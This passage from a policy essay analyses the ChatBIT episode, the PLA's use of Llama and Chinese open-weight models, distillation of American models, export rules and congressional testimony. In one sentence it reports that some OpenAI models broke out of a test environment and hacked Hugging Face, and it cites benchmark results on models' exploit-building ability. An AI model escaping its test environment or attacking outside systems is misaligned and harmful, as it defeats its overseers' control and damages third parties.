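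Advocates could also point to polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023) reported that 47% of American voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for guardrails on AI, commissioned the survey from YouGov, which polled 1,118 voters online in early September 2023.

The institute admitted that it had simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision", since most people would not know what a model's weights are. The loss of precision may have been more than slight, because someone who has never heard of weights has to guess what open-sourcing would let people do. The word "powerful" also matters, because a voter could oppose releasing a powerful model and not mind the release of LLaMA-13B.

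In late June 2024 the institute polled 1,040 Americans and shared the results with TIME. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included the explanation that it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal hardly anyone would oppose. Sixty-three percent of respondents said that exporting powerful models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal, and 14% disagreed.

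The AI Policy Institute asked about exports again in January 2025 and got almost the same answer, 63% to 15%. Its *AIPI Toplines* gives the full wording. Respondents first read a case for each side. Supporters of a ban argued that China's progress in AI "currently relies on US technology" and that terrorists could use American models in cyber and biological attacks. Opponents argued that controls would hurt innovation, burden small companies and be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI. The institute left out the opponents' best argument, that China has good models of its own. DeepSeek released R1, which made this argument famous, during the three days of the survey.

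In polls taken well before Reuters wrote about ChatBIT, most Americans who had an opinion disliked the idea of China having powerful American AI. The polls cannot show whether open-weight releases gave China such AI, or how many people would still object if China already had something as good.

### The risk of talking about China

Wording also affects how much China seems to matter to voters. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), an anonymously reposted article, describes a July 2024 poll that asked whether Donald Trump should prioritize keeping ahead of China in AI or keeping Americans safe from AI. Voters chose safety by 15 points. In a second version of the question, they preferred secure models that would protect against Chinese competition to less secure ones that might protect free speech, by 43 points. The alternatives differ, so the results do not prove that people fear China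 more than AI. They do suggest that security against China is an easy case to make when the only competing concern is free speech, and campaigners for limits on open weights could use that argument.

Voters who hear that China is building weapons with American AI may conclude that America should build faster, which is a danger for safety advocates. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Transformer raised this problem when they wrote about ChatBIT. The Center for AI Safety could have drawn on its own newsletter, which opened with remarks by people around Trump that the staff found promising, including Tulsi Gabbard's comment that an AI arms race, like the nuclear one, has "no winners". Advocates can consistently oppose both an arms race and handing a rival their country's technology, but the second message spreads much more easily without the first.

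Mowshowitz came closest to a warning, though he was not discussing ChatBIT. In *AI #90*, from November 2024, he mocked OpenAI's pitch to the incoming administration as "Beat China!" and complained that it left out the government's role in keeping people alive. He also thought that advocates who talked only about misuse would get "hijacked" by people with no interest in the risk of human extinction. One would expect roughly the same to happen to an argument about ChatBIT if a committee chairman focused on China, such as McCaul, took it up. McCaul's bill did, however, list AI that escapes human control among the dangers.

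### The argument step by step

Put together, the advocates' case for restriction has four premises:

- Anyone, including a foreign army, can use a model's weights once the developer has published them.
- A licence does not stop a foreign army from using them.
- The army gets a counterfactual gain, meaning something beyond what the next best available model would have given it.
- The harm from that gain outweighs the benefits of an open release.

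ChatBIT supports the claims about access and licences, but the radar-jamming and war-game projects are clearer evidence because they used a model that Meta had released to the public.

The ChatBIT paper provides no evidence for or against the other two premises. An army gains from a published model only if it is better than the best model the army could otherwise get, and only until somebody else releases one as good. Without a comparison between ChatBIT and a Chinese model, there is no estimate of that gain. And no experiment on a military chatbot could show how much open weights benefit hospitals, universities and small companies.

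People draw two conclusions from the argument. The first is that the United States should restrict open-weight models now, as McCaul seems to suggest in his post on X. This holds only if models like those already in circulation help adversaries enough to outweigh the models' benefits. The second is that developers should stop publishing weights above some threshold of capability. That follows if a sufficiently dangerous model will one day exist and publishing it would give an adversary something it lacked.

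The Foundation for American Innovation clearly held the conditional view, and the Center for AI Safety's wording suggests that it did too. ChatBIT adds little to this view. It shows that Chinese military researchers will probably try to use a dangerous model when one appears, but few people had doubted that.

### The comparison with other free software

Few people dispute that a foreign army can use published weights, but Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that this was not a reason to withhold them. In *On Civilizational Triumph*, he pointed out that the PLA almost certainly runs on software that Americans gave away. Its computers use Linux, and its engineers write in American programming languages and may well train their models with PyTorch, a free software library that Meta also created. Ball called ChatBIT the "least impactful use case of AI" he had ever covered.

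He regards this spread of American software as a victory. Programmers around the world learn some English to code, and much of the software they use comes under licences that Americans wrote and American courts usually interpret. He argued that if America is to have the same success with AI, people in China will use American AI for some purposes that Americans dislike.

The Foundation for American Innovation had already rejected a different comparison with Linux. Mark Zuckerberg had said that open AI models would be safe for the same reason as open software, because anyone can find a flaw and propose a fix. The foundation replied that a model is a huge array of numbers that no one can read, and that it soon goes out of date, so it does not improve through years of public repair. This is a good answer to Zuckerberg but not to Ball, whose point about influence doesn't depend on anyone fixing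 bugs.

A better answer is that an operating system helps an army in the general way that electricity does, while an advanced model might do a specific, dangerous job, such as finding a way into an enemy's computers. Ball partly accepted this. He noted that America would never sell China its missiles, but said he did not know whether AI would turn out to be more like a weapon or a programming language, and that people who were sure it was a weapon were guessing too.

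### Whether closed models would keep China out

Another reply is that withholding weights would not keep the technology from China. William Hannas made this point about joint research in his "cookie jar" remark to Pomfret and Pang. His centre at Georgetown had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI.

Ball and Keegan McBride added a second route in their Just Security essay of 7 November. A Chinese company can distil a closed model without having its weights. They noted that Alibaba's Qwen still told some users that it was Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up such a statement from chatbot transcripts on the web.

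The advocates can answer that these routes provide much less than a file of weights. A scientist who reads a paper or works with an American colleague learns how to train a model, but still needs the chips to do it. A company that distils a model must also do its own training, and the resulting model may be much weaker than the original. The American developer can also make distillation harder, and OpenAI had begun to block access from China for this reason.

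In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which ranked among the best models in the world, and an American official accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away the model's performance. If Ball is right, competitors can learn less from closed models' answers than his 2024 essay implied, which helps the advocates' case. But it would also mean that Chinese laboratories can build excellent models mostly by themselves, which weakens the case more than the first point helps it.

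### Whether the PLA gained anything

The argument from ChatBIT is weakest in its claim that Llama gave the Chinese researchers something they could not have got elsewhere. Ball and McBride called the first LLaMA, released in early 2023, "ancient by AI standards", and argued that China had many models that matched or surpassed American ones. They cited Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some Chinese models ranked in its top ten.

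Ball reported in Hyperdimensional that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA ranked last, at 155th, while the best Chinese model ranked 6th, ahead of Llama 3.1. Votes for pleasant answers are a poor measure of military value, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about 150 places. The advocates' own writing contained similar evidence. The issue of the Center for AI Safety newsletter that covered ChatBIT listed "very capable" new open-weight models from the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba among its links. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #90* that Tencent's model generally beat the largest Llama 3.1 on published tests, although he wanted to hear from people who had used it before believing the results.

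In this reply, Ball and McBride compared LLaMA with the Chinese models of November 2024, but the ChatBIT paper was already in print that June, and Ball himself placed the work in 2023. A fair comparison would use the best Chinese model the team could have downloaded when it began the work. That model might have been worse than LLaMA, or at least had fewer free tools available for it.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* supports the idea that Llama once helped China. It says that many Chinese laboratories, hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, first built their models on Llama and its architecture, but that China's best models did not depend on American ones for long. If Meta's releases helped China, they probably did so mostly through these civilian companies, whose later models the PLA could then use. A military chatbot known to be built on Llama is more newsworthy, but its effect is much smaller.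 The advocates would have had a stronger case if they had written about the companies.

They could also concede everything about 2024 but argue that the gap would widen later, as the Foundation for American Innovation predicted it would under chip controls. So far the gap has narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Uren reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of the leading open-weight models at four to seven months. The models it examined were Chinese and predated Kimi K3. The two estimates used different methods, but neither seems to show the "formidable lead" that the foundation expected.

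If an American company published its best model tomorrow, the PLA would still get a model four to seven months ahead of what Chinese laboratories could offer. That lead hardly matters for summarising news about foreign armies, but it might matter a good deal for breaking into computer networks, since an intruder who gets in during those months can stay after everyone else has caught up.

### What openness is worth

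Ball and McBride focused on the benefits of open weights. Training an advanced model costs so much that many countries can take part in AI only by building on someone else's open weights. China wanted to be the supplier, and its models were already gaining users in poorer countries. Ball and McBride wrote in Just Security that if Washington restricted American releases, it would hand much of the world market to its adversaries "for free". Ball said America would then resemble BMW or Hermès, making luxury AI for the rich while everyone else used China's.

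Chinese companies seem to share this view of how markets work. Zixuan Li, a director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in late 2025 that a company like his had to be open "for people to use our models", according to Uren. His remark also suggests that openness mainly helps companies that struggle to win trust or customers in other ways, a situation OpenAI was not in.

Later events weaken the claim that restriction would cause an American defeat. Without the ENFORCE Act, American companies remained free to publish weights. By 2026 China produced the best open-weight models anyway, largely because its companies kept publishing their strongest models and most American companies did not. Ball and McBride could fairly say that a ban would have made things worse. But their essay presents the choice of whether to publish weights as one for policymakers, and it turned out to be mostly up to the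 companies.

Opponents of restriction claim a second large benefit, that open models help defenders. Transformer's 8 November issue quoted an editorial in *The Economist*, which repeated Zuckerberg's view that open AI "should help defenders more than attackers" and added that the information needed for a biological weapon is already online. Hashim replied only, "Citation needed!"

That was a reasonable complaint in 2024, and there is now at least one good example. In July 2026 some OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed American models, but their safeguards hindered the work because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Uren, the model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job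 that would normally take days, and no sensitive data left the company.

The benefits of openness should face the same counterfactual test as the harms, and this example passes because the closed models had failed. The test matters because defenders can sometimes get what they need from a closed model. Google's Big Sleep was not open to the public, but it found a flaw in a free program that everyone could then use safely.

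One investigation also does not easily support a general claim about the balance between attack and defence. Uren thinks open-weight models will soon be able to carry out a hack like the one on Hugging Face, and he cites research showing that people can quickly remove such models' safeguards. The argument about defenders applies to software, where a fix found once protects everybody, but radar jamming has no such fix. If Llama helps a Chinese aircraft jam an American radar, being able to download Llama too would help the radar's operator little.

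### Where a threshold would lie

Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation agreed on more than their tone suggests. The foundation called open models a "boon" for research and business so far, but expected the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits eventually. Ball wrote that the most advanced AI might one day be too dangerous to publish, as Zuckerberg himself had said. They disagreed about how soon that would happen and who should bear the burden of proof until then. The foundation wanted the government to have its powers ready. Ball feared that a ban would come within a year, cover models that did not deserve it, and leave the largest companies in sole control of the technology.

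Some people in the safety movement would rather wait before campaigning against open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on the subject, and that he was neutral too. He expects open weights to become untenable eventually, but he thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters and react strongly once a small one has happened. He would therefore save the movement's influence for AI takeover, where there may be no small disaster first. He expects that if criminals use open models to hack companies, people will see the damage and demand action. He also argues that AI will double the deadliness of a biological attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold, but admits that such attacks are so rare that this early warning may never come.

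Mowshowitz disagrees. One section of *AI #179 Part 2*, also from 2026, is titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

Alexander's plan suits crime better than military use, because victims of crime usually notice and complain, while an army that gets real help from an open model has every reason to keep that secret. By the time the help became visible, it would be too late to recall the weights. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence of military harm therefore needs some way to test models before release, as the Foundation for American Innovation implied when it relied on leading companies to use "reasonable care and discretion".

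Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, may already have crossed a threshold in one area, exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026) quotes a September report by Anthropic's red team, the staff who test what models can do in an attacker's hands. On 100 randomly chosen exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had never succeeded, and the red team wrote that a "meaningful threshold has clearly been crossed". Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can run the model repeatedly and needs only one success.

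GLM-5.3 is Chinese, so no American rule about publishing weights could have prevented it. This is a problem for both the strong argument and the conditional one, because a threshold that binds only American companies does little against the PLA once Chinese laboratories reach the same level.

Acen therefore looks to international rules. She proposes that governments use existing meetings on military AI to agree on common standards, share early warnings of suspicious military uses and encourage states to disclose their projects. She also wants developers to build in safeguards such as Llama Guard, Meta's program for detecting harmful outputs, and the usage restrictions on the BLOOM model. Neither would have stopped the Beijing team, because Llama Guard is a separate filter that a user can leave out, and BLOOM's restrictions depend on the same kind of licence that failed in Llama's case. Early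 warnings are more promising, but somebody would still have to find the evidence, which in this case had been in a Chinese journal for more than four months before Reuters reported it.

Beijing may restrict open-weight models for its own reasons. Uren reported in July 2026 that it was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, and he doubted that a government that values control so highly would tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. Such restrictions would reduce what criminals and other countries could download, but the PLA could still use China's best models at home and would have no greater need for an American one.

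## What Chinese military researchers have used since

Without access to LLaMA's weights, the ChatBIT team would have needed another model. Patents, papers and purchasing records give a fair idea of which models it could have used, and of how much the PLA can get from American models whose weights remain secret.

### Chinese open-weight models

For her 2025 study of generative AI in PLA intelligence work, Haver collected articles from military newspapers, papers by PLA researchers, patent applications, procurement records and defence contractors' publicity material, mostly from 2023 onwards. She did not check whether any of the tools worked. Chinese writers use the term "large model" loosely, so she counted a reference only if other information confirmed that the model was generative.

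The procurement records contained hundreds of likely references to generative AI. Haver found three likely cases in which the PLA or the defence industry bought it, or tried to buy it, for intelligence work, and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. The three likely cases were fairly routine. One buyer wanted to collect and translate news and social media posts and ask a model questions about them, another wanted early warning of epidemics, and a shipbuilding institute wanted tools for preparing technical documents.

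DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first military procurement document to mention the company dates from February. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references. Some were repeated references to the same documents, so there were fewer purchases than references, and the records do not show whether any purchases were for intelligence. But DeepSeek came up far more often than ChatGLM or Qwen. The Chinese software company TRS has also indicated in an annual report that "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities use its DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. Companies write annual reports partly to impress investors, but inventing military customers would be risky.

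In February 2025 the arms manufacturer NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The Taipei Times (2025), republishing a Reuters investigation, described the vehicle as powered by DeepSeek. This claim is hard to interpret, because a language model is poorly suited to steering at that speed and R1 had been out for only a few weeks. Perhaps DeepSeek interpreted orders or planned routes. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found procurement documents that showed the PLA adopting DeepSeek. They reported that PLA experts envisioned future uses for it throughout the chain from surveillance to command.

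The House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee examined more recent PLA purchasing records for their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), issued on 20 November. The report mainly concerns American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of the PLA records.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
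|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, which users could adapt locally | GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models for developing software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
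| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range | DeepSeek |

A cyber range is a training environment where people practise on computer systems. The notice of 10 July was for a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which makes it the most worrying of the five. But a notice describes what a buyer wants and does not prove that anyone delivered it. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

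Llama does not appear in IANS's descriptions of the five records. This is only weak evidence that the PLA has stopped using it, because the committees were investigating Chinese models and would naturally have chosen records that mentioned those models.

The May document requires a model that can run on a network without internet access. This rules out any model that runs only on its developer's servers, so the PLA needs models with downloadable weights, and by 2026 it could list four Chinese families of them. Stanford HAI notes that DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Neither licence bans military use.

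A Chinese developer may also be able to help the PLA directly, which Meta never would. According to IANS, the committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

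Some of Haver's cases, unlike the records from 2026, are old enough to help show what was available to the ChatBIT team in 2023 or early 2024. DataExa, a Xiamen company that reportedly counts the PLA Navy among its clients, was promoting a "military large model" called Tianji by November 2023, seven months before the ChatBIT paper. DataExa's development platform included Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM, and video of the product indicates that its intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM. In September 2024 the company applied for a patent on a way to fine-tune a military model from Qwen. One aim was to reduce hallucination, as it had been for the ChatBIT team.

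A month later, a NORINCO research academy applied for a patent on a much more ambitious system, also based on ChatGLM. The academy proposed to fine-tune a military model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data on weapons, as well as public material. It claimed that the model could support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The patent office granted the application in May 2025, though a patent does not show that the system works.

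Tsinghua University and Zhipu published the weights of a six-billion-parameter ChatGLM in March 2023, the month LLaMA leaked, and the Chinese company Baichuan published a 13-billion-parameter model that July. Without LLaMA, the Beijing team would most likely have used one of these. The chatbot might have been a little worse, or a little better because the Chinese models had seen far more Chinese text, but it is hard to believe the PLA would have noticed the difference.

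### Distillation from closed American models

People can learn from a model's answers even if its weights are secret. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar answers. This is much like the fine-tuning that produced ChatBIT, except that another model writes the training examples. The student can be any model whose weights the developer has. LMSYS made Vicuna this way in 2023, using shared conversations with ChatGPT.

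A teacher model is especially useful if it writes out its reasoning, because the student model can then learn the reasoning as well as the answer. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a project by Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The researchers had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight responses to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their own model.

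Cheung's article came out on 30 July 2026. The next day, Reuters published *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), which covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. As with ChatBIT, Reuters and Cheung relied on much of the same material, including over 60 papers that Cheung had analysed. But according to the report's full text on the news site MyJoyOnline, Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more military-linked cases itself, so this report is more independent of Jamestown than its 2024 report.

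In one of the clearest cases, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted a model that could summarise computer code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung quotes their finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision. He thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, while Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit.

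Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that sorts social media posts. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

Haver had already found signs that military institutes were using closed American models. In June 2024, the month of the ChatBIT paper, the AMS War Research Institute applied for a patent on a method for turning online news into structured data about political and economic events. The applicants discussed fine-tuning their model through OpenAI's interface to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had never released. Two researchers at another AMS institute were helping to build ChatBIT on Llama at about the same time.

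Reuters reviewed 80 papers and patents but did not report how many involved distilling an American model. It names no American teacher model in two of its most military examples. In one, the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and in the other, AMS researchers ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Engineers everywhere use distillation to make their own models smaller. Cheung writes that most of the research on distillation for public security seems to involve Chinese teacher models.

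He also claims more for some papers than they seem to support. He presents one from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal a model's origin, but its title and his own note indicate that it is about slipping a tampered model past the defences of a system that several parties train together. The notes to three other papers appear to be mixed up, so a reader who looks up the Claude project finds an article on attacks against military command systems.

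The papers probably understate what the PLA can do now. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so these experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024.

Even with these caveats, the evidence shows that closing a model's weights is not enough to keep its abilities from the PLA. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 private, but Unit 96941 still got a substitute for the one job it needed done.

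But Unit 96941 got a substitute for GPT-3.5 for only that job. A student model learns mainly what the prompts cover, and nothing in the accounts of the unit's model suggests that it could replace GPT-3.5 in general. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and does not bring independence from the best models. With the weights, the unit would have had all of GPT-3.5's abilities, including those its prompts did not cover. The weights would also have made distillation more effective, because a student model can learn more from the probabilities that a model calculates for every possible next token than from the words that a closed service returns.

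Distilling a broad range of abilities takes so many prompts that the developer may notice and could close the accounts involved. Fudan University recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were 1,000 tokens long, the total would be 16 billion tokens, a lot for the later stages of training but only about a thousandth of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1. A laboratory would therefore still need a good base model of its own.

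People disagree about how much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that distillation clearly helps but that several other factors matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists. Cheung, who is not dovish on China, calls distillation's role "not decisive". On either view, closed weights alone would not have stopped Chinese models from improving.

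### What Chinese laboratories took from Llama

Stanford HAI and the DigiChina project reported that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama's weights or architecture. China hawks can therefore reply that the Chinese models the PLA now uses may be as good as they are because of Llama. How much Llama helped each laboratory depends on whether it used the weights or the architecture.

A laboratory can use a model's architecture without its weights. The architecture is the number and size of the model's layers and the calculations they perform. The Stanford HAI brief links to examples of borrowing with and without the weights. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca was built from Meta's weights by adding Chinese words and characters to the vocabulary and continuing the training on Chinese text. The start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi model but trained the weights itself.

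Keeping the weights secret would have prevented only the first kind. Meta's researchers had described the architecture in their LLaMA paper, and had built it largely from ideas others had published. One of these, a method for representing the order of words, came from a company in Shenzhen. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models the PLA now asks for by name, also based the designs of their first language models on LLaMA's and trained their own weights. To keep the design from them, Meta would have had to stop publishing its research as well.

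The weights probably still helped. A laboratory with no good model of its own could practise fine-tuning and testing on Meta's, and its engineers could use the free software written for Llama by people around the world. This may have saved some laboratories months of work. Stanford HAI does not estimate how many, and there are reasons to doubt that the number was large. Tsinghua had published GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022, before ChatGPT or LLaMA existed. DataExa, NORINCO's academy and the PLA office network chose later GLM models, so one of the military's main options did not start from Llama.

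Any help Llama gave came early. By the time McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba had both published models they had trained themselves. DeepSeek then moved away from Llama's design to a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of the model's weights for each token and so needs less computing power. Stanford HAI considers DeepSeek's version, released in December 2024 and January 2025, particularly effective. Meta adopted a mixture of experts for Llama 4 a few months later.

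Llama also lost its advantage in free tools and derivatives. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on the site that month were built on Chinese base models.

The hawks are therefore probably right that Llama gave Chinese laboratories some help in 2023, and that the PLA benefited indirectly. If Meta had kept the original LLaMA secure and not released Llama 2, it might have delayed the Chinese models somewhat. By 2025, restricting Llama could no longer have delayed them.

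### How close Chinese models are in late 2026

On general tests, the best Chinese open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best American closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes the lower figure from a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The upper figure comes from the British estimate of July 2026. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind, so the lag has changed little in a year and a half, although both countries' models have become much more capable.

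At the end of 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena. Stanford HAI warns that developers can game such rankings, though gaming is unlikely to explain all 22.

The models also depend less on American hardware. Zhipu's GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, works with chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so an army that downloads it may not need American chips to run it. GLM-5 scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

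Hacking, a task that armies care about, is a partial exception. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well it could attack computer systems. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete attack. Kimi K3 ranks among the best models in the world in general use, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives its overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

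That gap seems to have narrowed by September, when Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.3. The House chairmen wrote in their foreword that it could build exploits about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is hardly different from six, and GLM-5.3 succeeded somewhat less often than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. But the chairmen have a point about the word "safely", because the danger that kept Mythos Preview from general release in April remains now that anyone can download a comparable model.

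Chinese models are already good enough for some jobs listed in the PLA's purchasing documents, such as office work and medical records. The cyber range is the clearest case where an American company might still deny the PLA something by withholding its weights.

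## How the episode was used in US policy in 2025 and 2026

### The January 2025 export rule

On 13 January 2025, ten days after the ENFORCE Act lapsed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to do much of what McCaul had wanted. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened controls on chips and, for the first time, put the weights of some AI models under export control. A company needed a licence to send those weights to any foreign country. BIS would normally grant one for a group of close allies and refuse one for all other countries.

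The rule applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had kept the weights private. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, traces the exemption for open-weight models to the old exclusion for published software and technology. The ACLU and its allies had wanted Congress to write that protection into the ENFORCE Act, and BIS now provided it on its own initiative. Llama 3.1 was exempt on both grounds, since Meta had published its weights and its training had taken little more than a third of the threshold.

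BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). There is no reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Because BIS measured power by training operations, the threshold for the exemption would have risen whenever a model trained with more operations was published. If Meta had published a Llama trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have become exempt, whoever made it.

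Fine-tuned versions of published models were also exempt unless the extra training exceeded a limit, which ArentFox Schiff puts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or higher. ChatBIT's fine-tuning took perhaps 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about six million times less.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the exemption, quotes BIS as judging that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks". The essay is a weak source because the website LessWrong rejected it as machine-written, but the quotation is consistent with the law firms' accounts. The word "currently" left BIS room to change its position, much as NTIA had left itself room in 2024.

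Ten weeks after the Reuters story, the Biden administration warned in a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that countries of concern were already using AI, "including U.S.-made AI", for dangerous purposes such as cyber operations and mass surveillance. It did not name Llama or ChatBIT, and it promised that the rule described in the fact sheet would not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The administration thus acknowledged the general problem but declined the remedy that McCaul and some safety advocates had drawn from it.

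Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had backed the ENFORCE Act, praised the rule as "national security 101", but some advocates were disappointed. Axios (2025) reported that groups like Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted export controls to also account for open models.

Both law firms expected most of the rule to survive the change of president, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-tier customers, and neither objection concerned open weights. The withdrawal lifted restrictions on the closed models that the rule had covered but did not affect Llama.

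### Wynn-Williams's testimony

ChatBIT came up again in Congress on 9 April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. She was a former director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, and had just published a memoir critical of the company.

In her written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) said that the company began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other technologies in 2015, hoping to win access to the Chinese market. She said there was "a straight line you can draw" from those briefings to the recent news that China was developing military AI with Llama. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) took this to refer to the Reuters report.

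She gave some evidence for the start of the line. She quoted internal documents in which Facebook's sales pitch was that it could help China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream". Her later written answers to Senator Cory Booker, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), described demonstrations of facial recognition and photo tagging, and advice on servers, storage and the layout of data centres. Some of this was less secret than it sounds, because Facebook had been publishing designs for its servers and racks since 2011.

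She gave no evidence linking the briefings to ChatBIT. According to Roll Call, she left the company in 2017, more than five years before Meta released the first LLaMA, so the briefings she witnessed could not have covered the model. The Beijing team also didn't need a briefing to download and fine-tune LLaMA. Facebook's efforts to win favor in Beijing may well deserve investigation, but ChatBIT would have been just as easy to build without them.

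Her claims about Chinese companies are partly right. She testified that Llama had "contributed significantly" to advances like DeepSeek's, and Chinese laboratories did borrow from Llama's design. In her answers to Booker she went much further, saying that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama and would have been impossible without it. The source she cites is an Amazon guide to running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models", which DeepSeek made by training existing Llama models on R1's answers. The guide is evidence that DeepSeek found Llama convenient to train, but it doesn't show that R1 came from Llama.

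Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". He said that Zuckerberg's interest in offering services in China had been public for more than a decade, and that Meta did not currently operate its services there. His statement did not address the briefings or Llama. For a response on Llama, The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* used Meta's 2024 reply about a "single and outdated" model, which it attributed to another spokesman, Andy Stone. It also described ChatBIT as "powerful", which neither Reuters nor the Chinese abstract supports.

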